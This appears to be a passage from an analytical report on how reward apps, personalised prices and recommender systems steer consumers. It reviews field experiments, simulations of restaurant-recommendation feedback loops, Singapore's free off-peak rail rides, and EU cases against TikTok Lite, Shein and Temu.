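Personal prices can benefit most customers even when customers as a whole lose. Suppose two employers would pay up to $400 each and a third would pay up to $1,200. Moving from a flat $327 to personal prices of $277, $277 and $900 saves the first two $50 each and costs the third an extra $573. ZipRecruiter's personal prices tended to favour smaller firms and those that offered their staff fewer benefits. Customers as a whole can therefore come out ahead if a dollar matters more to those who get little from the service. Dubé and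 Misra calculated an average that gives such customers the most weight, and by that measure uncapped personal prices were 39 per cent better than the flat $327.

The uncapped results call for some caution because about a quarter of the recommended prices were above $399, the highest price tested in the first experiment. Restricting the data that the firm may use does not reliably help customers. In several of the cases that Dubé and Misra simulated, removing some customer information left customers with even less surplus.

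The trade association CCIA cites this experiment to defend personalised pricing. It argues that such pricing can improve fairness because it mostly means discounts for price-sensitive customers, who are often poorer. The advantage for smaller firms gives this argument some support. But the experiment involved employers buying a business service, so it doesn't show what would happen to poor households buying groceries.

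The Microeconomic Insights summary *Does Personalized Pricing Improve or Harm Welfare?* reports a similar split among taxi passengers in Prague. Economists used 1.9 million ride requests to model, rather than test, what would happen if the taxi app Liftago set fares itself instead of letting drivers bid for each passenger. In the model, a single fare formula for everyone cut passengers' surplus by about a third. Personal fares cut it by another 2 to 3 per cent, although 62.5 per cent of passengers did better than under the single formula. The passengers who cared least about price and waiting lost about half their surplus.

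The Prague model also included a public menu that offered everybody a quicker pick-up at a higher price. This earned the platform between two-thirds and nearly all of the extra profit it could make by studying each passenger's willingness to wait. Studying willingness to pay as well was far more profitable, with an extra profit of about 8 per cent. A rail agency only needs to know who is willing to wait, so an open off-peak discount might achieve most of the effect of a personalised one.

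Surplus is the closest measure of welfare in this research, but using it this way assumes that people buy what is good for them. That assumption is reasonable for an employer reading a price quotation. It works badly for a compulsive shopper, because the model counts a purchase they can't resist as one they value highly. An app that found more such shoppers would appear to increase their welfare.

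### The sleep reminders that kept people up

The most surprising recent field experiment is the short-video platform's sleep campaign, in which late-night use rose by 14.75 per cent. Luo and colleagues analysed 200,000 users of one of China's largest platforms, half of them from the treated group, during a week in spring 2022. The intervention was tiny, because the platform raised the ranking of sleep reminders only until a user had received one, which altered at most one of the roughly 400 videos an average user gets in a day. Only 18 per cent of the treated group received a reminder, compared with 2 per cent of the control group. The researchers estimate that late-night use rose by 93 per cent among people who received one because of the campaign. Eight weeks later, late-night use in the whole treated group was still 3.6 per cent higher.

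Luo and colleagues' explanation, which they call forced exploration, is that the campaign revealed an unmet taste for celebrity videos. A recommender that shows someone few such videos collects little evidence about whether they like them, so if it underestimates their interest, the error persists until something forces it to show more.

Two findings fit this account. The types of video that gained most in the recommendations tended to be those that celebrity fans had already been getting, such as games and anime. Use of live streams, which the campaign's ranking change did not affect, stayed the same, so people had probably not just grown fonder of the app.

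Other findings fit the theory less well. Celebrity videos rose only from 2.03 to about 2.06 per cent of recommendations, which seems too small a change to keep people up at night. Luo and colleagues reply that the system also got better at choosing videos within each category, since users watched a larger share of its recommendations in nearly every category. But that would also happen if the reminders had simply made people want to watch more, which the researchers accept they can't fully rule out. They also report that recommendations changed most for people who had previously received a moderate number of celebrity videos, as their theory predicts, but these differences are too small to distinguish from chance. Stopping the recommender from learning for half of the treated users would have tested the mechanism directly.

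The experiment recorded time on the app but not sleep or how users felt the next day. The campaign failed at its stated aim, but it did not necessarily harm users, some of whom may have found videos they liked better and thought the lost half hour worth it. The platform, which earns money from use, gained either way. Luo and colleagues suggest that firms could run such campaigns deliberately to discover users' hidden tastes, though they acknowledge that this conflicts with the purpose of a wellbeing campaign.

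### Persuasive explanations and loyalty games

Apps can also change what people choose by changing how they explain a recommendation. *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (Halimeh, Jannach and Müller, 2026) reports two randomised studies, one on instant coffee and one on hotels, with 529 participants in total. These were academic user studies, not tests on a firm's customers. A recommender matched products to each participant's stated preferences, and a language model wrote an explanation for every suggestion.

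Some explanations mentioned only the participant's preferences, and others added plain facts about sustainability. Two more versions presented the sustainability information more persuasively, one by reframing it and the other by telling participants what other people choose. Plain facts left choices essentially unchanged. Sustainable options made up 69 per cent of selections with the reframed version and 67 per cent with the version about other people. Participants were no less satisfied with what they chose.

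Halimeh and colleagues argue that this respects autonomy because every option remains available. That defence is weak on most of the accounts of manipulation discussed earlier, which consider how an influence works as well as whether people can refuse it. Participants who got the plain version had the relevant facts and were not persuaded, so the wording made the difference. A hotel chain could use the same method to promote whichever room earned it the most. Users expect an explanation to show why the app recommended something, and they can't rely on it if the operator chose the wording to increase sales.

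The studies measured what people chose and what they thought of the system. They didn't measure whether anybody's consumption became greener over time, or whether people would still feel satisfied if they learned that a language model had written the text to persuade them.

Loyalty games add challenges and progress displays to ordinary shopping rewards. *Game-like loyalty features drew more engagement in an online grocery study* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a test of one by Qing, Deng, Zhang and Mai, published in the *Journal of Retailing and Consumer Services*. The researchers randomly assigned 500 members of a UK panel to a game-like or a standard loyalty scheme on a grocer's digital platform. People in the game-like scheme did its tasks more often and reported a stronger emotional bond with the retailer.

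The effect on shopping is much less clear. The researchers found an indirect statistical link, through engagement, between the game and how often people bought groceries. But they randomised only the type of scheme, not how engaged people were. People who engage more with a grocer's challenges may already shop there often, which could explain the link between engagement and purchases. In interviews, some participants liked meaningful challenges, while others worried about privacy and excessive competition. Nordqvist points out that a customer might complete a task without buying more, or might just buy earlier than planned. Measures of engagement and emotional bond also don't show whether households saved money or threw away more food.

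### What sales figures leave open

None of the studies above measured later regret or debt, which weakens the case both for and against commercial coupons. A 31 per cent redemption rate doesn't prove that the mall exploited a third of its shoppers or that it served them well. Even when an effect is certainly causal, as with the rise in late-night viewing, people could have welcomed the extra purchases or viewing, regretted them, or welcomed some and regretted others.

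Firms often hold data that could give some indication of whether customers regret a purchase. At ZipRecruiter, 38 per cent of customers who joined at $99 a month stayed for at least four months, compared with 25 per cent of those who joined at $399. Early cancellation can be a sign of regret, but an employer may also cancel because it has filled the job. Shops have similar data on returned goods, but this measure doesn't work for purchases such as meals, which can't be returned.

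Firms also decide which of their experiments outsiders hear about. ZipRecruiter allowed Dubé and Misra to name it and describe the tests. The video platform remains unnamed, and it did not tell even the researchers how strongly it had boosted the reminders. Some published results are unflattering. One of these papers describes a wellbeing campaign that backfired and the other a price rise of about 150 per cent, but both outcomes were good for business. A firm that found its coupons worked best on people in debt would have little reason to publish, so the lack of such findings is weak evidence that the problem is rare. Selective publication can also make targeting look more powerful than it is, if firms don't publish the tests in which it made no difference. This problem applies equally to critics who cite the published effects to show how easily apps control people and to firms that sell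 targeting.

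## Simulations and observation of systems in use

Outside researchers have so far had to simulate what happens when most of a city follows an app's suggestions for years while the app keeps learning from the results. They can observe what people do in schemes open to everybody from the first day, such as free train rides, but usually without a control group.

### Three years of restaurant suggestions

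Weng, Mauro and colleagues (2026), in *Recommendation Feedback Loops Shape Urban Income Segregation and Venue Visitation*, simulated an app that suggests places to eat in Boston, San Francisco, Detroit and Chicago. They started from phone location records for October 2016 to March 2017. From these they selected 8,000 residents in Chicago and 4,000 in each of the other areas, with equal numbers from the poorest quarter of neighbourhoods, the richest quarter and the two in between. The records fix when each person goes out to eat and for how long, and the app influences only where. Each meal out works like this:

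1. The software draws a maximum distance, based on how far residents really travelled to places that were new to them.
2. It finds the venues within that distance of the person's last stop that still have room. A venue with ten recorded visits in the matching week of the original data can take fifteen.
3. The algorithm ranks these venues and suggests the top 20.
4. The person picks one of the 20, and is more likely to pick one with a high score.

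After each simulated week, the algorithm retrains on the previous four months of visits, most of which soon come from its own suggestions. The six-month schedule repeats for about three years. Weng and colleagues also ran a version in which each algorithm trains only once, to separate the effect of the feedback loop from that of the original ranking.

They compared four fairly simple algorithms. The table gives the results for Boston.

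| What the algorithm ranks by | Accuracy | Income segregation | Venues without visits, trained once | Venues without visits, retrained weekly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person's own past visits | 0.322 | 0.353 | 15% | 46% |
| Venues that share visitors with the person's usual ones | 0.308 | 0.283 | 5% | 21% |
| Where people with similar habits go | 0.271 | 0.225 | 19% | 62% |
| Where everybody tends to go next | 0.066 | 0.182 | 12% | 47% |

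Accuracy here means how well an algorithm trained on the first four months of real visits predicts the next two, with 1 as a perfect score. Platforms typically use this kind of test to choose an algorithm. It takes place before the app has influenced anybody, so it can't detect the feedback loop's later effects.

### Who eats where

Experienced income segregation measures how unevenly a person's time in venues spreads across income groups. Let e₁ to e₄ be the person's exposure to each of the four groups, meaning the group's share of customers' time at the venues the person uses, weighted by how long the person spends at each. The score is

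S = ⅔ × (|e₁ − ¼| + |e₂ − ¼| + |e₃ − ¼| + |e₄ − ¼|)

It is 0 for an even mix and 1 for someone who is exposed to only one group.

Suppose the poorest group accounts for 70 per cent of customers' time at a diner and each of the three other groups for 10 per cent, while at a noodle bar the poorest group accounts for 10 per cent and each of the others for 30 per cent. Somebody who splits their time equally between the two has exposures of 40, 20, 20 and 20 per cent, which gives a score of 0.2. If an app leads this person to spend three-quarters of that time at the diner, the exposures become 55, 15, 15 and 15 per cent, and the score doubles to 0.4.

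The score doesn't measure whether customers talk to each other or are even in the building at the same time. It also uses the typical income of each person's neighbourhood instead of their own income, so a well-paid tenant in a poor district counts as poor.

In all four areas, the most accurate algorithm was also the most segregating, leaving people 15 to 21 per cent more segregated than their real visits had. In Boston the average segregation score rose from 0.291 to 0.353, and for residents of the poorest neighbourhoods, who were already the most segregated, it rose from 0.360 to 0.413. Distance alone doesn't explain the segregation, because simulated Bostonians who chose at random among the venues within reach had an average score of only 0.163.

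The size of the increase depends heavily on the main simulation's assumption that everybody follows the app's suggestions on every trip. The most accurate algorithm does well because it suggests only places people already know, and people mostly return to those. Simulated residents who follow it therefore never try anywhere new, although real residents sometimes did. Hardly any real app has that much influence. In the mall experiment, shoppers redeemed only 31 per cent of even the best-targeted coupons. When Weng and colleagues tested lower rates of following advice in Boston, from 25 to 75 per cent, the algorithms kept the same order. The ranking therefore seems fairly robust, but 15 to 21 per cent is better read as an upper estimate of the increase.

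### Venues that drop out

With weekly retraining, between 21 and 71 per cent of venues had no visits from simulated residents in the final months, depending on the area and the algorithm, compared with 5 to 30 per cent after a single round of training. Retraining accounted for more than half of the loss in every case. A café that gets no visits for four months drops out of the training data, and the algorithm then stops suggesting it. If everybody eats where the app suggests, the café gets no new visits that would return it to the data.

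A venue can "disappear" in this sense without closing. The simulated residents are few compared with the 9,000 to 22,000 venues they had originally visited in each area, so many venues depended on only a handful of recorded visits. Tens of thousands of other people in the location data keep eating where they always did, and a real café also has passers-by. The simulation gives good reason to think that retraining can deprive quiet places of recommendations, but it can't be used to estimate how many would go out of business.

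The result also varies with the algorithm. A newer neural-network method, which Weng and colleagues ran only in Boston, left 18 per cent of venues without visits, fewer than any of the four in the table. The algorithms that mixed income groups best hurt small businesses, because they sent everybody to the same places and left 45 to 71 per cent of venues empty.

Quiet neighbourhoods lost the most visits. A neighbourhood's earlier level of activity mattered much more than its income. A typical increase in activity cut a venue's odds of losing its visits by 48 per cent, compared with 8 per cent for a typical increase in income. The paper's summary mentions the two effects together, which makes the income effect sound larger than it is.

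### Promoting less popular places

Weng and colleagues tested a remedy that a platform could add to its existing algorithm. It gives each venue a new score:

new score = (1 − λ) × original score + λ × bonus

The bonus is larger for venues that few residents have visited in the past four months. The original score and the bonus both run from 0 to 1, and λ sets how much the bonus counts. If λ is 0.35, a popular café with an original score of 1 and no bonus gets 0.65. A quiet café with an original score of 0.6 and the full bonus gets 0.39 + 0.35 = 0.74, so it moves above the popular one.

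In Boston, the only area where they tried it, this cut the number of unvisited venues by 54 to 75 per cent and reduced accuracy by 11 to 15 per cent. Segregation fell by 4 to 14 per cent under three of the algorithms and rose by 1 per cent under the fourth. With the most segregating algorithm, people were still 13 per cent more segregated than in reality, compared with 21 per cent before. These figures come from a single run for each algorithm, though the number of unvisited venues also fell sharply in repeated runs at other settings.

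A personalised version hardly worked. It matched each person's suggestions to their own past share of less popular venues, and its effect on the number of venues without visits ranged from a 9 per cent fall to a 1 per cent rise. Most people had visited few such places before, so the software went on suggesting few. The cruder rule that treated everybody alike did much more good, although operators often present personalisation as a benefit in itself.

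The drop in accuracy is a poor measure of what users lose under the remedy. Bellogín, Dietz and colleagues (2025), in *Point of Interest Recommendation*, criticise research in this field for relying on accuracy, because it favours popular places that are easy to predict. Travellers can easily find those without an app. Suggesting a good restaurant that the person has never heard of also counts as a mistake under this measure.

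But some restaurants are quiet because the food is bad. The simulation doesn't distinguish these from good restaurants that people have overlooked, or model whether diners enjoy their meals.

### The earlier New York and Tokyo simulation

An earlier simulation found that an app's suggestions can make each person's choice of venues more varied while reducing variety across the city as a whole. *The urban impact of AI* (Mauro, Minici and Pappalardo, 2026) used voluntary check-ins on the app Foursquare from 2012 and 2013. The New York data covered 1,083 people and about 23,000 venues. In each simulated choice, the person either followed a suggestion or chose independently, according to a standard model of how people balance returning to familiar places with trying new ones. Mauro and colleagues varied the share of choices that followed suggestions from none to all.

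The study measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all venues get equal numbers of visits and rises as a few venues take more of them. When everyone in the simulation used one deep-learning algorithm, the average person's coefficient fell from about 0.2 to 0.09, so people spread their visits over more places. The coefficient for the whole city rose by about 47 per cent, to 0.7. Both changes happened because the app sent people to places that were new to them, but sent different people to the same ones. The most popular tenth of venues received 33 per cent of the links between people and places in the original data, and 57 per cent of first-time visits in the simulation. The results for Tokyo were similar.

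In both simulations, the choice of algorithm mattered a great deal, and the method based on venues with shared visitors did least to concentrate visits. The results differ on whether that method does any harm. In New York it made the city slightly more equal than independent choice did, while in the later simulation's four areas, retraining it made visits 6 to 9 per cent more concentrated than training it once. These are different comparisons, so the results don't flatly contradict each other. The later simulation deserves more weight because it has better data and, unlike the earlier one, limits how many customers a venue can take.

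Neither simulation includes coupons. A coupon would presumably make people more likely to follow a suggestion, which would strengthen the loop. Coupons would also change which places the app suggests, because venues that pay would rise in the ranking. Mauro and colleagues note that their model leaves out this kind of sponsorship. If the busiest chains bought most of the coupons, visits would become even more concentrated. If quiet cafés bought them to fill empty tables, or a city paid on their behalf, coupons could have the same effect as the re-ranking remedy. The café across the road from Mira's station could lose out or recover, depending on who pays, and nobody has simulated either case.

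Whether an app helps can also depend on what proportion of people follow it. Mauro and colleagues cite a simulation of navigation services in Milan in which emissions rose when very few or very many drivers followed the advice, and fell when about half did.

### Singapore's free off-peak rides

Singapore has tried an open off-peak offer on a whole railway line. Since 27 December 2025, passengers who start at any of six stations in the north-east, or on the local light railway, travel free on weekdays, without registering, if they tap in before 7.30 or between 9.00 and 9.45. On the same day, the Land Transport Authority (LTA) also simplified the points programme for connecting and alternative buses and increased its rewards (LTA, *Free Morning Off-Peak Rail Rides*, 2025).

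LTA's *8% of NEL Commuters Shift Out of Morning Peak* (2026) reports the first results for the North East Line (NEL). About 6 per cent of commuters had moved out of the morning peak by early January and nearly 8 per cent by early February. On the busiest stretch, the fall in peak passengers was equivalent to adding two trains. That figure is especially useful because it measures crowding directly, which BART's randomised trial was too small to do.

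The reported shift has since grown. AsiaOne's *Free off-peak morning train rides in northeast Singapore extended by a year* (2026) gives 9 per cent for May and 10 per cent for October, against a target of 7 per cent. It is unclear what these percentages measure. The article describes the 10 per cent both as a reduction in crowding and as a figure for off-peak ridership, while Lianhe Zaobao's *约10%乘客错峰出行 非尖峰时段免费乘车计划延长一年* (2026), a report of the same announcement, describes it as the share of passengers who changed their travel time.

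The share of all passengers who leave the peak, the share of peak passengers who leave it, and the rise in the off-peak share of travel are different quantities. Suppose 10,000 people use the line each morning, 6,000 of them at the peak. If 10 per cent of all passengers leave the peak, the peak loses 1,000 people, or 17 per cent of its load. If 10 per cent of peak passengers leave, it loses 600. If free rides attract new passengers, the off-peak share can rise even if nobody leaves the peak.

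### What caused the shift

The free rides and the larger rewards started together, so the results can't show how much each contributed. By early 2026, 25,500 people had joined the points programme and about 2,100 a day were benefiting from it. Of those 2,100, 1,600 were getting money back on a bus ride before or after a free train ride, and 500 had switched from the train to an express bus. LTA puts this at the equivalent of half an extra train, compared with two extra trains for the whole package. Most of the change probably came from the free rides, then, and some of the 1,600 might have taken a free train even without the bus rebate. Starting the rewards three months later, or at only half of the stations, would have given a much better estimate of their separate effect.

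Without a control group, it is also hard to rule out other causes. Five new direct bus services to the city centre began in mid-December, less than two weeks before the scheme, and would have taken some passengers off the trains anyway. CNA's *Sengkang West LRT Inner Loop to resume train services on Oct 4* (2026) reports that one loop of the light railway that feeds the line was closed from 19 April to 4 October 2026. The closure complicates the later figures, because passengers who faced a slower trip to the station may have changed when they travelled. A comparison with similar stations on other lines would help account for citywide changes in travel, but not for local ones like these.

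There were also incentives before the launch. The Ministry of Transport's *Fares, payment structure, journey planning* describes a discount, dating from 2017, of up to 50 cents for tapping in before 7.45. Some of the people most willing to travel early had presumably switched already, so the new figures show the effect of replacing a small discount with a free ride.

Even so, the scheme very probably changed when some people travelled, though the exact size of the effect is uncertain. The change appeared within days of the launch and has lasted for months, and slow trends such as flexible working don't usually cause such sudden shifts. The Ministry of Transport's *Clarifications on Free Morning Off-Peak Rail Rides Scheme on NEL* (2025) also reports that about 7 per cent of commuters left the morning peak under a similar offer in 2013. But that figure also comes from a scheme in use, so it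 has some of the same weaknesses.

The value of the shift depends partly on how many free rides go to people who already travelled off-peak. If 30 of every 100 passengers already did so and eight more join them, the government gives away 38 rides to move eight people. BART targeted its offers to avoid this waste, but needed people's travel histories to do so. Singapore has instead dropped the requirement for a qualifying travel history from its points programme. A simple public rule costs more in free rides, but passengers can understand it and don't have to give up any data to benefit. The scheme will now run until December 2027, which leaves time to publish its cost per shifted trip.

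### Pokémon GO and the people in the way

Rewards with no monetary value can move people around a city. Pokémon GO, a phone game released in July 2016, places virtual creatures on a map of the player's real surroundings. Players collect useful items at PokéStops, which are real places such as statues, churches and shops.

Pokémon Go got people walking more, at least for a while. *Gotta catch'em all!* (Howe, Suharlim and colleagues, 2016) used step counts that iPhones had stored automatically for 1,182 young American adults, 560 of whom played the game. In the first week after installing it, players walked 955 more steps a day than the comparison with non-players would predict, but this gain shrank to nothing by the sixth week. *Influence of Pokémon Go on Physical Activity* (Althoff, White and Horvitz, 2016) found a larger increase of 1,473 steps a day over 30 days, but among especially keen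 players who also wore a fitness tracker. The researchers did not decide who played in either study. Comparing each person with their own earlier walking removes some other differences, but people may have installed the game just when they felt like going out more.

Businesses near the rewards seem to have gained. Pamuru, Khern-am-nuai and Kannan (2021), in *The Impact of an Augmented-Reality Game on Local Businesses*, found that restaurants close to a PokéStop attracted more online reviews after Pokémon Go came out. Reviews are only a rough measure of customer numbers. Some of the extra diners may also have come from restaurants without a PokéStop nearby, in which case the city as a whole gained less than the restaurants near one did.

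Some people also played while driving. Faccio and McConnell (2020), in *Death by Pokémon GO*, used police reports from Tippecanoe County, Indiana, to compare road accidents before and after the game's release. Accidents increased disproportionately near PokéStops. Faccio and McConnell attribute to the game two deaths and a total cost of $5.2 million to $25.5 million in the county over the first 148 days. Their extrapolation to a national cost of $2 billion to $7.3 billion is much less reliable, because the county has a large university and may have had an unusual number of players.

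Police reports generally can't show who was playing, so the evidence against the game is where and when the accidents happened. More pedestrians around PokéStops could explain part of the increase, but that would still be a harm caused by the game. Either way, some of the people harmed had never installed it. A trial that recorded only players' steps would have missed this harm and made the game look like a success. Similarly, a reward app whose offers can be claimed only by reaching a place before a deadline gives some users a reason to hurry or to look at their phones while driving.

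### Spending and saving points in Japan

Observing real purchases can also show how people use their points. *Modeling User Redemption Behavior in Complex Digital Incentive Environment* (Matsui, Teramoto and colleagues, 2025) used records from Zaim, a Japanese household budgeting app that tracks both money and loyalty points. In 2022, the Japanese government gave people up to 7,500 points, worth 7,500 yen, for steps such as linking their health insurance to their digital identity card. Recipients chose a commercial loyalty scheme through which to receive the points and could spend them at any shop in that scheme.

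Matsui and colleagues compared 349 users who received the full grant on the same day in September with 12,192 users who did not. They adjusted for age, region, household and earlier spending. In the first month, recipients spent about 1,200 more points than the others, or 16 per cent of the grant. The extra spending peaked in the third week, which looks more like planning than impulse.

Most users let points build up and spend them in larger amounts, even though they could put a single point towards a purchase and saved points earn no interest. Some, especially younger users, put them into investment funds. This suggests that users don't treat points as play money. A scheme whose points expire after six months, as Singapore's do, will therefore take back some of the reward from people who tend to save.

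The data are too weak to support the researchers' suggestion that points did not replace cash. They detected no change in recipients' other spending, but an extra 1,200 points is small compared with what a household spends in a month, so recipients could have cut their cash spending by the same amount without the researchers detecting it among 349 people. The users had also chosen to track their budgets, and were probably more careful with points than most.

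People received the grant for registering and could spend it wherever they chose. A reward app whose points must be spent at one café by Friday leaves much less room for saving or planning, so its users may not be as patient as the grant recipients were.

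## Case histories of reward apps

### TikTok Lite

The Japanese government's points rewarded people for a few official tasks, such as linking their health insurance to an identity card. In April 2024, TikTok launched TikTok Lite, a separate version of its video app, in France and Spain. It rewarded activities that people can keep up for hours. Users earned points for watching and liking videos, following creators and inviting friends to join, according to the European Commission's *TikTok commits to permanently withdraw TikTok Lite Rewards programme from the EU*.

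The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, required TikTok to assess the programme's risks before launching it. TikTok had not done so, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *TikTok to permanently withdraw TikTok Lite rewards programme from the EU*. On 22 April the European Commission, which enforces the DSA, opened formal proceedings over concerns about addiction, and TikTok suspended the rewards soon afterwards. TikTok promised to withdraw the programme from the EU permanently and not to launch another that got round the withdrawal, and on 5 August the Commission made both promises legally binding. Fortune (2024) quoted TikTok as pleased with an "amicable" outcome.

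The case took fifteen weeks, very quick for a dispute of this kind. This was probably partly because the Commission could object to the missing risk assessment without first showing that anybody had come to harm. The case closed with no finding that the points had made people watch compulsively. The points may have had that effect, but the scheme lasted only a few weeks and left little evidence for or against it.

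Users knew about the points, so people who define manipulation as hidden influence would find little to object to in them. The better objection is that TikTok paid people for viewing time, whether or not they were glad they had watched. As with Mira's free coffee, the payment also makes what people do weaker evidence of what they like.

### Shein

The European Commission's case against the Chinese online retailer Shein also concerns points, but the Commission has made no finding about them. *Commission launches investigation into Shein under the Digital Services Act* (2026), dated 17 February, announces formal proceedings over addictive design, including points or rewards for engagement, and the sale of illegal products, including child-like sex dolls. The proceedings also cover whether Shein explains its recommender systems well enough and offers users one that doesn't rely on profiling.

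Shein replied that it would continue to cooperate, that it had invested in risk assessments and protection for younger users, and that it had sped up age checks for restricted products, according to Reuters' *EU probes Shein over sale of illegal products, addictive design*. In the reply as Reuters quotes it, Shein mostly responds to the complaint about illegal goods and doesn't defend the reward points.

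Opening proceedings means the Commission thinks a practice deserves investigation. In its announcement, it says only that addictive features "could" harm users' wellbeing. But it has good reason to investigate points and recommendations together, because points give people a reason to keep opening the app and the recommender determines what they see there. If users can't find out why a dress appears at the top of the screen, they can't tell whether the shop put it there because it expects them to like it or just because it earns more from it.

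### Temu

Temu, another Chinese marketplace, has faced several European proceedings at once. Press reports can make them look like one, but only some concern how Temu steers shoppers.

| Proceeding | Subject | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer-law action | Forced games, pressure messages, fake discounts and fake reviews | Authorities accepted Temu's commitments on 26 November 2026 |
| DSA, assessment of risks | Illegal products | €200 million fine in May 2026, action plan accepted on 26 October |
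| DSA, measures to reduce risks | Illegal products | Preliminary finding of a breach on 17 November 2026 |
| DSA, design and recommendations | Addictive features and opaque recommender systems | Under investigation in February 2026, no finding announced by then |

The EU fined Temu for not properly assessing how illegal products on its marketplace could harm consumers, as EconoTimes' *EU Gives Temu Four Months to Carry Out Digital Services Act Plan* (2026) explains. The fine had nothing to do with rewards. The resulting plan requires Temu to examine whether its recommender systems help to spread illegal goods, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026). That is a narrower question than whether the recommendations serve the people who receive them. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Temu in breach of the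 Digital Services Act* also concerns illegal products, and the company can still contest a preliminary finding.

The consumer-law action bears more directly on reward apps. In November 2024, the European Commission and a network of national consumer authorities told Temu that many of its practices broke EU consumer law. Belgium, Germany and Ireland led the case. Two years later the authorities accepted commitments from Temu, which the Commission set out in *Temu commits to complying with EU consumer protection rules* (2026). Temu agreed to remove games such as "spin the wheel" that people had to play before entering the marketplace. It also agreed to stop messages such as "almost sold out" that press people to buy, and to distinguish real price cuts from comparisons with a reference price.

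The commitment on prices matters because the value of a discount depends on the price it is taken from. Suppose a shop always sells a lamp for £40 but displays it as reduced from £80. A 10 per cent coupon then saves the customer £4, but the saving appears on screen to be £44.

As the Commission describes it, the commitment on games covers games that people are forced to play, so a wheel that shoppers can choose to spin would apparently remain allowed. The change helps someone who just wants to buy a lamp, but it does less for people who find the wheel hard to resist, who have the stronger complaint about manipulation.

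National authorities will monitor whether Temu keeps its commitments and can fine it if it breaks them. Like TikTok's withdrawal, however, the commitments apply only in Europe. They cover shoppers in the EU and its partners in the European Economic Area, but not in Britain.

### What an audit of shopping screens can show

In November 2026, the UK government published *Online choice architecture mapping*, a study in which researchers carried out 630 simulated shopping journeys on seven platforms. They followed set tasks and noted each design feature that could shape a purchase. Salvador (2026) reports in *UK shopping study finds pressure cues vary across platforms and stages* that they found an average of 15.7 different features per journey.

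That average includes features that can help shoppers, so it is not a count of tricks. Reviews can help people choose, and they appeared on product pages in 96 per cent of journeys that reached one. Confirmation that an item had gone into the basket can stop people from buying it twice, and it appeared in 81 per cent.

Games and similar features appeared in 99 per cent of journeys on one platform and in none on another. The share of journeys with pop-ups and prompts ranged from zero to 87 per cent, depending on the platform. A large online shop can evidently operate without games, so a platform that uses them is making a choice. Salvador warns, however, that the figures cover only seven platforms and don't represent all British retail.

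An audit of this type can't measure harm, because harm depends on what shoppers would have done without the feature. Two shops that show every visitor a prize wheel would get the same score, even if people in one close the wheel and buy what they came for, while many in the other buy a second coat to use the prize and later regret it. The audit would also miss much of the personalisation, since a researcher following a script doesn't have the purchase history that leads an app to offer one customer 10 per cent off and another 20.

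People who commission an audit sometimes rule out any judgement of harm from the start. In 2023 the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's consumer regulator, ordered similar research from the consultancy that later evaluated the Wolverhampton trial. Its *DPS Schedule 6 (Order Form Template and Order Schedules)* (2023) told the consultancy not to assess explicitly whether practices were harmful or legal, to improve the chances that everything could be published. A regulator that may later take a shop to court has reason to be cautious, but if such a report doesn't mention harm, that isn't evidence that the practices are harmless.

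*The prevalence and potential harm of defaults in online shopping*, another British project, examined 558 consumer journeys in early 2024 for defaults, such as a preselected delivery option. According to Alma Economics' *Potentially harmful online choice architecture* (2024), 49 per cent of the websites and apps had defaults, rising to 69 per cent in retail. The researchers judged most of the defaults harmless because they did not steer customers to more expensive options. They then tested the effects of defaults on 6,000 people in a simulated shop.

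An auditor can at least see which delivery option costs more, but can't tell from a prize wheel itself whether it harms users. That depends on what they buy next and how they feel about it afterwards. Finding out would take a randomised test that recorded returns and later satisfaction as well as spending.

### Carrot Rewards

Carrot Rewards used many of the same methods for a public purpose. Carrot Insights, a private Canadian company, developed the app with support from the Public Health Agency of Canada and several provincial governments. British Columbia was the first province to take part, and the app became available there on 3 March 2016. It gave people loyalty points for downloading it, referring friends, completing health quizzes and engaging in other health-related behaviour. *Examining Responsiveness to an Incentive-Based Mobile Health App* (Brower and colleagues, 2020) describes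 how it worked in its first months.

A new user chose one of four commercial loyalty schemes, which gave points towards cinema tickets, petrol, groceries or flights. Over the next five weeks, the app offered one or two quizzes a week on subjects such as healthy eating. Each quiz took one to three minutes and earned between US$0.04 and US$1.48. Four health charities reviewed or approved the content. Partner organisations sent their members 1.64 million emails promoting the app, which eventually reached a million downloads across Canada and 500,000 monthly users.

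Within weeks, the company cut the points for some quizzes, largely because its popularity had made the rewards too expensive. Brower and colleagues studied the cuts using records from 54,917 people. They estimated that reducing a quiz's points by 10 per cent made people only 1 per cent less likely to respond.

That result is very attractive to an operator short of money. Suppose 1,000 people each earn 10 cents for a quiz, costing $100 in total. If the operator cuts the reward to 9 cents and loses ten people, it pays $89.10, saving nearly 11 per cent while losing 1 per cent of its audience. People may have stayed because they valued the quizzes for their own sake, or because they didn't notice the cut or couldn't easily convert points into money. Brower and colleagues cite research suggesting that consumers generally overvalue loyalty points. If that explains the result, the public scheme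 was saving money because its users overestimated what their points were worth.

Other features seemed to matter more than the number of points. People who collected cinema points were far more likely to stay engaged than those who collected petrol points. But users picked their own scheme instead of being assigned one at random, and keen film-goers may differ from drivers in age, spare time and other ways. One of the paper's four authors also worked for Carrot Insights. The figures offer useful hints about design but don't firmly establish cause and effect.

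They also concern engagement rather than health. The published results for walking were modest. Carrot Rewards added about 116 steps a day, compared with roughly 1,400 during Singapore's National Steps Challenge, according to the health researcher Pooya Soltani in the University of Salford's *Will NHS England's 'Marathon a Month' Challenge make us healthier?* (2026).

At an ordinary pace, 116 steps take a little over a minute. People usually defend such small effects by saying that they add up across a country. Brower and colleagues cite an estimate that Canada's health system would save 2.1 billion Canadian dollars a year if the share of people who take fewer than 5,000 steps a day fell by 1 per cent. However, if everybody gained 116 steps, only those in this group who already took at least 4,884 would reach 5,000. The app could have done more good if a small number of very inactive people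 accounted for most of the gain, but the average doesn't show whether they did.

The scheme also collected sensitive information. To register, people gave their age, gender, postal code and loyalty card number. Two of the early questionnaires asked about smoking, alcohol, mental health and other personal matters. Anyone aged 13 or over could join and answer such questions for points, because the age limit came from the commercial loyalty schemes rather than from a judgement about health privacy.

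Carrot Rewards closed in 2019. Closure tests whether an app like this can be trusted, because user records can be among a failing company's most valuable remaining assets. People who trusted the app because governments and charities supported it may not have realised that a private company held their answers. Public funders' influence over what happens to such records is greatest before they hand over the money.

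### Movement 26.2

England is about to try a similar mix of public purpose and commercial rewards. In July 2026, NHS England, which runs the country's health service, announced Movement 26.2, a walking challenge due to start in January 2027. Participants will be asked to cover 26.2 miles, the length of a marathon, each month. They will record their progress on a website, phone or smartwatch and receive rewards for completing the challenge.

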